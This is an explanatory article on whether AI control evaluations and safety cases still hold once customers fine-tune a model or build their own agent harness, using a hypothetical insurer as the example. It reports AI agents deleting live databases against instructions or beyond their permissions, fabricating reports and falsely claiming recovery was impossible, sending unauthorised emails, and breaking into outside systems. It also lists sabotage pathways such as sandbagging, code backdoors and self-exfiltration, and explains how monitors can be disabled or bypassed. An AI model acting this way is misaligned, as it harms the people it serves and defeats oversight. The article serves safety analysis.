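# Do AI control evaluations still hold after customers fine-tune the model or build their own agent harness?

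## What a control evaluation certifies and what customers can change

AI control is an approach to AI safety that relies on safeguards around a model and does not assume that the model is trustworthy. The safeguards can be software that monitors the model's actions, limits on the files and tools it can reach, or people who review its riskier steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. The full set of safeguards a company uses when running a model is called the control protocol. A control evaluation tests this protocol. The testers assume that the model is working against the safeguards and measure how often serious harm would get through.

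Providers, the companies that train large models and sell access to them, often let customers decide what the models are used for. A customer is a business or developer that builds a product on the model. It may train the model further on its own data, give it standing instructions and connect it to its own databases and servers. The people who use the resulting product are the customer's end users. The provider ran its control evaluation before the customer made any of these changes, on its own version of the model and in a test environment it built. How much of the result still applies afterwards depends on what the evaluation established.

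### From a test to a safety case

The result of a control evaluation usually serves as evidence in a safety case, which safety-critical industries used long before AI developers did. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses very similar wording, taken from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares existing definitions and quotes one in which the system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". The definitions differ on how safe a system must be, but they all refer to safety in a particular setting rather than the safety of a model by itself. If a customer changes the setting, the argument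 therefore no longer covers the system, even if the change is harmless.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also finds that work on AI safety cases rarely treats them as something to keep up to date throughout a system's life, as engineers do in older industries. That gap might be tolerable for a model that only its developer uses. But much of the change to a model on general sale comes after release, from customers who had no part in writing the safety case.

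A control argument is only one of several that a safety case can contain. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues set them side by side in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), where scheming means the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They split the risk into three factors:

Pr(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = Pr(the AI can scheme) × Pr(it will scheme, if it can) × Pr(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it does scheme)

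An unacceptable outcome is an event that evaluators define in advance and the safeguards are meant to prevent. A developer could argue that the first factor is low because the model lacks the necessary abilities, or that the second is low because training gave it good goals. Control arguments concern the third. If safeguards hold that factor to one in a thousand, the product can be no larger than one in a thousand, whatever the other two are. This makes the approach appealing while nobody can reliably verify a model's goals. However, Balesni and colleagues warn that present methods would very likely yield miscalibrated numbers, and they offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning.

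Balesni and colleagues also sketch how a control evaluation could proceed, though they note that nobody has tried this process extensively in practice. A blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they would hold. A red team names a safety property that it thinks the AI system could still violate and proposes a test. A judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to undermine the safety case and whether the test is fair. If the judge accepts the proposal, the red team runs the test. If the safeguards fail, the blue team has to improve them and a new round starts. If they hold, the red team makes another proposal, until it has none left that the judge accepts. The red team can continue testing after release, and the judge can pause or restrict the deployment in response.

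A control protocol may rely largely on a trusted monitor, a second model that the provider believes is safe and that is often weaker than the deployed one. The deployed model takes too many actions for people to review them all, and a short run of actions might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The monitor therefore gives each action a suspicion score, and if the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the action or sends it to a human reviewer. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that do. If a deployment produces 100,000 harmless actions a day, a false-positive rate of 1% gives reviewers 1,000 false alarms a day, which is why providers don't set the threshold very low. The provider measures both rates on the actions of the models it tested, so these rates, too, are specific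 to the tested setting.

### The claim as a conditional

Put together, the claim that a successful control evaluation supports has the following form:

**For every model *m* in the tested set *M*, with safeguards *P* running in environment *E*: Pr(*U* | *m*, *P*, *E*) ≤ ε**

Here *U* is the unacceptable outcome and ε is the stated bound. The claim covers a set of models because testers generally need stand-ins to learn what a hostile model would do, such as a version of the model instructed or trained to attack the safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to such arguments, includes the supporting claim that the AI system fails at test versions of the harmful task even after fine-tuning (further training) to perform it. *M* can therefore include some fine-tuned models from the start, but it is harder to determine whether it includes a particular customer's model.

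A bound like ε could come from red-team testing. If a red team made 300 independent attempts to bring about *U* and all of them failed, the success rate would be below about 1% per attempt, with 95% confidence (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). Because this bound is per attempt, a safety case for a year of use also has to estimate how many attempts a hostile model would get before someone caught it. The bound applies to a customer's deployment only if attempts there would resemble the 300 in the test, with the same kind of model, the same safeguards and the same tools available.

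When a customer changes one of these conditions, the claim no longer applies. The customer's version may be just as safe as the tested one, or safer, for example because it has fewer tools, but the evaluation gives no bound for it. Getting one requires testing again or arguing that the difference does not matter.

Read strictly, the conditional would never apply, because test conditions always differ somewhat from deployment, even when the provider runs the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between controlled tests and real use. Every safety case therefore relies on a judgement that some differences are harmless. That judgement is harder to defend when customers change the system, because their changes can be large and they often make them without knowing which assumptions the evaluation depends on.

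*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, states that a safety evaluation applies to one specific artifact and that its result does not transfer to modified versions. The worst case in that paper is a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Once anyone can download them, the developer has no way to evaluate modified versions before people use them. When a provider keeps the weights to itself, the tested model can still differ from the one in use, but the provider runs the modified versions on its own machines, so it can detect abuse and withdraw access.

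### What a customer can alter

The most obvious thing a customer can change is the model. Balesni and colleagues list the assumptions behind each type of argument. For alignment arguments, which concern the model's goals, they explicitly include the assumption that neither developers nor users will modify the system in a way that invalidates its alignment, for example by fine-tuning it. Their list for control arguments doesn't include this assumption. This makes sense, because a control argument starts from the premise that the model may be hostile, so testers have already allowed for a customer accidentally spoiling its goals. The control list does, however, include the assumptions that the testers drew out the model's full abilities and that the safeguards stay effective throughout deployment. Fine-tuning can undermine these assumptions by giving the model a skill that the red team didn't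 have to account for or by changing how its actions look to the monitor.

A customer also supplies most of the environment. Bengio and colleagues use the term "deployment environment" for a system's use case together with the technical and institutional context in which it operates. This includes the tools, the data and the staff who are supposed to notice when something goes wrong. A provider may have tested its safeguards around a programming assistant in a sandbox, where the model's actions cannot affect outside systems. The same model in a hospital's records system has different opportunities to do harm. Balesni and colleagues list a changing environment as one reason safeguards can lose their effect over time.

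A control safety case has to show that everything the AI system puts out is safe, and according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the most straightforward way to build one is to have a monitor check all of it. If a customer's software carries out some actions where the monitor cannot check them, *P* is still running but no longer covers all of *E*. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, says that customers who fine-tune a model can train away defences that depend on the model's own behaviour. They cannot change a separate moderation classifier, per-account rate limits, external sandboxing or the power to suspend an account, unless they also control the platform on which the model runs. That exception matters because a customer who writes the software around the model controls part of the platform. The survey rates safeguards by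 reasoning rather than experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

The remaining two parts are easier to overlook because they can change without any engineering work. The first is the meaning of *U*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the definition of undesired outcomes crucial to a control safety case, and simplifies the task by concentrating on catastrophes. A provider's list might include the theft of the model's weights but is unlikely to include the deletion of a particular firm's customer records. The second is the set of adversaries. In *Safety Cases*, a control argument assumes that the AI system and some users will follow their best strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome. An evaluation that treats the model as the only adversary is weaker evidence for the safety of a product that thousands of strangers can send messages to.

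No single party sees all five parts. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) and more than 100 contributors describe responsibility for AI agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community. They conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy.

### Fine-tuning, system prompts and harnesses

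Customers make their changes in three ways, and only one, fine-tuning, alters the model's weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's data or scoring rules. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* describes the main fine-tuning methods, which differ in what the customer has to supply.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides prompts with correct answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. This method suits classification, translation and text in a fixed format, and the prompts can include images.

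Preference-based fine-tuning needs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. The common variant, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures this change against the original model to limit how far the trained model departs from it. Customers use preference-based fine-tuning for qualities that are easier to recognise than to specify, such as the right tone in a chat message.

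In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A grader defined by the customer scores the model's answers, and training reinforces the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers) behind those that score well. OpenAI's guide suggests this method for specialised work such as medical diagnosis or finding relevant passages in case law. The customer chooses what to reward, but the training process determines how the model achieves it.

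With any of these methods, a provider can train a low-rank adapter instead of retraining the full set of weights. For example, one layer of a large model might contain a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. Training leaves *W* unchanged and learns two thin grids, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, and the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. The rank, here 16, limits how many independent directions the change can take. Training an adapter takes fewer resources, and the provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and add each customer's adapter when a request comes in. Because the evaluated weights are unchanged, an adapter can make it seem that the evaluation still applies, but the model that answers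 the customer uses *W* + *BA* and may not have been among those tested.

The second route is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer places ahead of every conversation. It can assign the model a role, set rules, explain a company's procedures and tell the model which tools to prefer. Changing it requires no training, so a customer can rewrite it at any time and the change applies from the next request. Customers often keep system prompts in their own code, and OpenAI is pushing more of them to do so by ending its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and advising developers to move the content into their applications.

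A harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. This is why Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The distinction matters most for agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness sends it the task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to run a database query. The harness runs the query and sends back the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. The harness therefore determines whether a request to delete a table is carried out, and the customer may have written all of it, including the rules for which requests need human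 approval.

### Who can still fine-tune a model

Any customer with API access to a model can write a prompt and build a harness. Fewer customers can fine-tune, and OpenAI is phasing out that access. On 7 May 2026 it closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

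Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which for most of them will be soon. Under its schedule as of November 2026, OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last day for new fine-tuning jobs. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 22 April 2026 that it would shut down fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October. The dates for each method are as follows.

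| Method | What the customer supplies | Models listed in August 2026 | Shutdown of fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Prompts with correct answers | GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini, 4.1 nano | 14 January 2027 (nano: 23 October 2026) |
| Supervised, with images | Images and correct answers | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| Preference-based | A better and a worse answer | GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini, 4.1 nano | 14 January 2027 (nano: 23 October 2026) |
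| Reinforcement | Prompts and a grader | o4-mini | 23 October 2026 |

Reinforcement fine-tuning thus lost its only listed model before the platform closed. In some cases, developers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The newest of these models dates from April 2025, and the replacement OpenAI recommends for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models is from the GPT-6 series. Customers of the self-serve platform were not fine-tuning the company's most capable systems, so they would have learned little about their own model from an evaluation of a 2026 flagship.

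Other companies besides OpenAI have sold fine-tuning. In 2025 Microsoft offered it for several OpenAI models through Azure, and Google offered it for some Gemini models. Amazon's Bedrock service covered Amazon's own Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Mistral had opened a fine-tuning service for its models in 2024, and in October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, which trains low-rank adapters on open-weight models. These offerings change within months, so the 2025 list is a poor guide to what each company sells at the end of 2026. Open-weight models are a steadier option for customers, who can download one and fine-tune it without anyone's permission. The drawback for control is that the provider's safeguards are left behind.

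### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical medium-sized insurer sells home and motor policies and receives several thousand claims letters each week. It buys access to a model from a provider that sells fine-tuning and has published a control evaluation with a good result.

The insurer first uses supervised fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter to train the model on 20,000 old claims letters and its staff's replies, so that the model learns the house style and the usual reasons for paying or refusing claims. A manager then writes a two-page system prompt, telling the model to act as a claims handler, settle clear cases without delay and refer anything above £2,000 to a member of staff.

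Finally, the insurer's developers build a harness that gives the model each incoming letter and two tools. The first lets the model read and update the claims database, where changing a claim's status to "approved" triggers a payment that night. The second is a shell, a command line on one of the company's servers. The developers added it so that the model could convert scanned documents and run the weekly reports, but it can do much more. The harness receives the model's requests and returns the results through the provider's interface, but the commands run on the insurer's machines.

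Nobody at the insurer has bad intentions, and each of these steps is ordinary. The provider's evaluation, for its part, was careful work on a programming assistant. The two settings compare like this:

| Part of the claim | In the provider's evaluation | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The released model and versions trained to attack the safeguards | The released model plus an adapter trained on 20,000 letters |
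| Environment | A software project in a sandbox | A live claims database and a shell on a company server |
| Coverage of the safeguards | A trusted monitor scores every command and its effects | The provider can see requests and returned results, but not everything a command does on the server |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Theft of model weights, disabling of the monitor | Also mass false payments, deleted records, leaked medical reports |
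| Adversaries | The model | The model, dishonest claimants whose letters it reads, and possibly an employee |

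## What counts as an unacceptable outcome in a customer's systems

The insurer has to prevent outcomes, such as mass false payments, that the provider's evaluation did not cover. The claim Pr(*U* | *m*, *P*, *E*) ≤ ε was evaluated with *U* as the provider's unacceptable outcomes, so it gives no bound on the probability of the insurer's.

Evaluators have to fix *U* before they start because every number they produce depends on it. Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and never gets the weights out, but deletes a log file in 12 of them. If the list of outcomes covers only the weights, the safeguards held every time, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% per attempt. If it also covers the logs, the safeguards failed in 4% of attempts. Evaluators who wrote the list afterwards could pick the result they preferred. With a fixed list, the red team also knows what to aim for, and the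 monitor's developers know which actions should score high.

### What a laboratory's list contains

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published such lists for its own use of its models. The first appeared in October 2025, when Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. It argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, as did the company's report on Claude Opus 4.1's successor line a few months later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an outside assessment by an organisation that tests AI models, describes the subject as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The pilot report had nine pathways to such outcomes. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, has eight:

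| Pathway | What the model would do | Misbehaviour required |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Deliberately do safety research badly, a little at a time | Frequent, simple |
| Targeted research sabotage | Tamper with a few important safety experiments | Rare, complex |
| Code backdoors | Leave security holes for later models to use | Rare, complex |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the training data of its successors | Moderate on both counts |
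| Self-exfiltration | Copy its weights out and operate independently | Rare, complex |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running unnoticed on the company's computers | Moderately frequent, complex |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine their research | Varied |
| Sabotage in major governments | Distort their decisions | Frequent, moderately complex |

None of these is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic chose intermediate outcomes because it expects that nearly all the catastrophic risk it is considering will pass through one of them or something similar. Intermediate outcomes also make testing possible, because a red team can check whether a backdoor got into the code but can't wait to see whether a later model uses it to cause a disaster.

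Six of the eight pathways involve Anthropic's own research and computers, and the other two involve AI developers and governments. None involves hospitals or insurers. Anthropic explains that it expects a substantial part of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from internal use, where its models are likely to get powerful access first. It did not monitor outside use for sabotage and had only voluntary reports from users and researchers.

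That focus is reasonable for catastrophic risk, but it leaves out conduct that could matter a great deal to a customer. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of significantly harmful actions. A business might disagree if its live database were an obstacle to an agent's task. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" that August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but neither rating measures how likely a customer is to lose its records.

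### The same action with and without permission

Stealing a model's weights is harmful whichever customer the model is working for, but whether deleting data is harmful depends on what the customer authorised. If an insurer's data policy requires it to erase claims after seven years, a command that removes all claims from 2017 is routine maintenance. Without such a policy, the same command destroys evidence the insurer may need in court.

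Suppose a provider's monitor receives 1,000 identical deletion commands from different customers, 990 of them authorised and 10 not. If it scores them on the command alone, they all get the same score. A threshold below that score catches all 10 unauthorised deletions but raises 990 false alarms, while a higher threshold misses all 10. A more capable monitor would do no better, because the command doesn't show whether the deletion was authorised.

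Files and messages raise the same problem. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* mentions emails that Claude Opus 4.6 sent without authorisation. The same emails might have been ordinary office work if the user had consented.

The provider usually receives the system prompt and the conversation, which may show what the customer wanted. They did in a well-known case from July 2025 involving Replit, whose platform lets people build software by instructing an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days using the agent to build an application around a database of business contacts. He declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should make no more changes. Tom's Hardware reports that he then discovered it had deleted the live database. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent also fabricated reports and user data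 and claimed that recovery was impossible. But *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* notes that Replit was able to recover the data.

Replit supplied both the agent and the database, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Replit as developer and deployer. Few companies have a better view of what their agent is doing. But Lemkin's freeze made the deletion a clear violation. The same command would have been correct if he had asked for an empty database to start again with. Since the freeze was an instruction to the agent, a monitor with access to the conversation could have recognised the violation.

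A less clear case occurred on 24 April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Published accounts rely largely on PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud host. A single call deleted a storage volume and the backups on it, and the most recent restore point was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find the records of customers arriving to collect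 their cars.

The agent later wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, but Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) also reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". A monitor that read such a command could have mistaken the deletion for permitted cleanup. The monitor would also have needed information showing that the volume held live data, which depended on how PocketOS had set up its account at Railway.

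### A billion dollars or ten million

A provider and a customer may agree on the type of harm but disagree on how much of it is unacceptable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered whether a customer could reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its internal use of AI. In that safety case, Google DeepMind claims that a scheming model could not cause "severe harm" but does not define the term. Barrett and colleagues assume it means more than $1 billion, which they note is far more than many customers would accept. The fictional robotics company in their trial sets its limit at a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

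The reviewers assumed a severe-harm threshold of $1 billion, which is 100 times the robotics company's limit of $10 million. A $50 million loss would exceed the company's limit but fall far below the threshold. The exact ratio means little because the $1 billion figure is an assumption, but even a much lower threshold would be too high for a company the size of PocketOS.

Financial loss is a poor measure of harm for some users. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) describes how Claude deleted a University of Chicago professor's current syllabus and a year of lecture notes when it was supposed to update page numbers. He recovered the files from Dropbox. Without that copy, he would have lost a year's work, even though the financial loss might have been small.

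Smaller harms can also happen faster. Anthropic's February report argues that most pathways to catastrophe probably take at least a few days to become irreversible, which gives people time to notice and intervene. Crane says the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A monitor that reviews actions an hour later may be adequate for catastrophes but too late to prevent a deletion like that one. Safeguards that pass a test on catastrophic outcomes could therefore fail to prevent the outcomes a customer considers unacceptable, even if they work as designed.

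Providers also have their own reason to care about small losses. If one flaw in a model cost 20,000 customers $50,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, even though no single customer's loss would come near the threshold.

### A definition in two levels

One list cannot serve every customer, but the provider can't leave the whole definition to customers either, because some of them may want the outcomes it is trying to prevent. A definition with two levels avoids both problems. For a customer *c*, the unacceptable outcomes are

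***U*<sub>c</sub> = *F* ∪ *S*<sub>c</sub>**

where *F* contains the outcomes the provider forbids everywhere and *S*<sub>c</sub> those the customer adds for its own systems. An event is unacceptable if it is in either set.

An outcome belongs in *F* if no customer has the authority to permit it. Examples include stealing the provider's weights, disabling the provider's monitor, and breaking into the systems of an organisation that hasn't agreed to it. In October 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported that AI agents doing research and evaluation work had exceeded their authorisation and reached live systems at Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* adds that none of the affected organisations had noticed. The AI developers found the intrusions in internal reviews and reported them. The provider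 may therefore be in a better position than the victim to judge this type of outcome. Some companies do hire security testers to break into their systems, but a provider can require proof of the owner's consent and forbid break-ins without it.

The customer's list, *S*<sub>c</sub>, covers outcomes that depend on its own permissions. A usable entry specifies the event, a limit and the person who can approve an exception, for example "no deletion of more than 50 claims without the records manager's approval". An entry such as "no harmful deletions" is of little use, because it doesn't define which deletions the monitor should treat as harmful. The customer should also consider how long the damage would take to undo. That depends on its backups, which the provider may know nothing about.

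With two lists, a safety case needs two bounds. The probability that at least one unacceptable outcome occurs is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the two lists:

Pr(*U*<sub>c</sub>) ≤ Pr(*F*) + Pr(*S*<sub>c</sub>)

If the provider can show that the first is below 1 in 100,000 a year and the customer can only show that the second is below 1 in 500, the total bound is 0.201% a year, and nearly all of it comes from the customer's list. Halving the provider's figure would only lower the total to 0.2005%.

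### Six actions at the insurer

The insurer's model could take any of the six actions below through its database tool or its shell. In the table, we assume that the provider sees the system prompt, the model's requests and the returned results.

| Action | Level | Could the provider judge it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a password found in a letter to enter a hospital's records system | Forbidden everywhere | Yes, unless the hospital has given consent |
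| Changes the harness so that results no longer reach the provider's monitor | Forbidden everywhere | Yes, if the request shows the change |
| Approves a £6,500 claim without referring it to staff | Customer's list | Mostly, because the system prompt sets a £2,000 limit |
| Approves 400 claims of £1,900 in one night | Customer's list | No, a storm could explain them |
| Deletes all claims from 2017 | Customer's list | No, the insurer's data policy may require it |
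| Sends a medical report to an outside address | Customer's list | No, the recipient may be the insurer's own medical adviser |

The provider could judge the first two actions without the insurer's help. To judge the £6,500 claim, it has to rely on a rule that the insurer happened to write into the system prompt, and it wouldn't know if a manager had approved the payment by phone.

The 400 smaller approvals add up to £760,000, but each one complies with the £2,000 rule. If the insurer normally pays out about £200,000 a night, it could add an entry that requires a manager's approval when the night's total exceeds £400,000. The monitor could then flag these payments without weather data. After a real storm, a manager would have to spend time on the approval, and payments would be briefly delayed.

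### Incomplete lists and narrow permissions

Customers will forget to list some unacceptable outcomes. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the analysis behind Anthropic's nine pathways took six months and information from hundreds of people. Even so, Anthropic describes its later list only as "sufficiently representative" of the risks. A customer such as an insurer's claims department won't put in that much work. PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive actions, but the rule, as the agent later quoted it, covered git commands, which manage versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes.

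A customer can make up for much of this by starting with narrow permissions. It lists the few actions the agent needs and has its systems refuse all others, so it doesn't have to list every harmful action. This also prevents outcomes nobody thought of, if they require a permission the agent doesn't have. At PocketOS, a token actually limited to its intended function would have stopped the deletion, regardless of what the written rule left out.

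Incident counts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, describes an analysis by the security company Cyera of public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of 344 incidents at companies, 137 caused real damage, and 65 of those involved deleted data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Cyera sells data security and is judging in hindsight, but its estimate fits what happened at PocketOS.

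The insurer could replace the shell with one program that converts scanned documents and another that runs the weekly reports. It could also remove the database tool's ability to delete. The model could then no longer take four of the six actions in the table, provided that the new programs are secure. It could still make both kinds of improper approval, because the insurer bought it to approve claims. The insurer therefore still needs written limits for improper approvals, wrongful refusals and personal information in letters to claimants.

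## When the customer may be an adversary as well as the model

A written limit on payouts or deletions only helps if someone enforces it. When an AI developer tests safeguards in-house, it can assume that the people running the safeguards want them to work. Its engineers keep the monitor on, its reviewers read the alerts, and whoever set the agent's task will say honestly whether an action was part of it.

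On general sale, the customer takes over some or all of these jobs. The chance of stopping a harmful action then depends on the customer as well as on the monitor:

**Pr(stopped) = Pr(monitor runs) × Pr(monitor flags the action, if it runs) × Pr(someone acts on the flag in time)**

A control evaluation mainly measures the middle term. Suppose that term is 95%. If a laboratory runs the monitor 99% of the time and its reviewers act on 99% of the flags, the safeguards stop about 93% of harmful actions. If a customer runs the same monitor on 70% of jobs and follows up half the flags, the safeguards stop about 33%. If the customer controls the monitor and wants the harm to happen, the safeguards stop none of it.

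The laboratory assumes what *Beyond Training* calls a cooperative deployer, one who applies the declared filters, reports honestly and accepts oversight. According to the survey, most work on governing AI systems in use makes this assumption without stating it.

### Four combinations of customer and model

A hostile customer, for present purposes, is one that wants to bring about an outcome the provider forbids. Its model may be aligned or misaligned, and so may an honest customer's. The provider can trust different people in each case:

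| Customer | Model | Who can run the monitor | Who can read the alerts | Who can define the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Aligned | Provider or customer | Customer | Customer |
| Honest | Misaligned | Provider or customer, out of the model's reach | Customer, plus the provider for outcomes it forbids everywhere | Customer |
| Hostile | Aligned | Provider | Provider | Customer, but only within the provider's rules |
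| Hostile | Misaligned | Provider | Provider | Customer, but only within the provider's rules |

If the customer is honest and the model is aligned, the remaining dangers are mistakes and outsiders, such as a claimant who sends the insurer forged letters. The customer knows what it asked the model to do, so it can usually judge an alert better than the provider can.

Laboratory tests come closest to the case of an honest customer with a misaligned model. That customer can be trusted to define the task and read the alerts, and also to run the monitor if the model's tools can't access the monitor's settings. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that relies on this trust. The service checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Customers can have the alerts sent to a system they run, and OpenAI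 advises them to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that in some cases the user can review the findings and let a paused conversation continue, though not if the request came through the API. This works well for honest users, but a hostile user could approve the action that the monitor had caught.

An aligned model may refuse to help a hostile customer, but only if it recognises the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to run fake profiles on dating apps. The company's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how it made money. The provider therefore can't rely on the customer's description of the task, and may need to examine many stored conversations together.

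If the customer and the model are both adversaries, the provider can't count on the model to refuse the customer's harmful requests. The two need not share a goal, since a criminal customer wouldn't want an agent that damages their own servers. But both may want to disable the monitor, and the customer can do things the model can't. A sandbox that kept the model away from the monitor during the evaluation won't stop a customer who owns the sandbox, so a red team that played only the model has not tested this case.

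### The customer who is in a hurry

Carelessness is probably much more common than hostility. A careless customer wants the safeguards to work but doesn't want to wait for them.

Suppose the insurer runs its own monitor, which needs two seconds to check each action, and the model takes 15 actions per letter. At 4,000 letters a week, the checks add about 33 hours of waiting. After a storm triples the number of letters, a developer switches the monitor off until the backlog clears. If the model is aligned, nothing bad happens, so the developer could easily forget to switch the monitor back on. While the monitor is off, a misaligned model has unmonitored access to live payments, just as it would under a hostile customer.

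OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises customers with sensitive security workflows to review each proposed action and to block actions when no review is available. Customers have to build these controls themselves, and a developer under pressure may let actions through without review. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but in the incidents Cyera analysed, agents almost always ran dangerous commands without asking for confirmation.

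A customer can also lose a safeguard without meaning to. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers, so a developer who chooses that interface for convenience loses that check. Customers are less likely to drop a slow safeguard out of impatience when the provider runs it. OpenAI sometimes delays a response while it runs extra checks, and it advises developers to add a loading spinner.

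### Evidence of hostile customers

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. They varied widely in scale:

| Actor, as Anthropic describes it | Scale |
|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
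| Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Dating-app company based in China | AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba, accused of copying Claude's abilities | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 |

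According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic said that humans often supervised the cyberattacks rather than carrying them out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80–90% of the work, and humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

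These are Anthropic's own findings and attributions, and the company competes with some of the firms it accuses. It also says it picked the most notable cases, not typical ones. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number shows the problem goes beyond a few famous cases, but not what share of customers is hostile. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, writes that Anthropic said it blocked each malicious activity it identified. None of these figures include operations it failed to identify.

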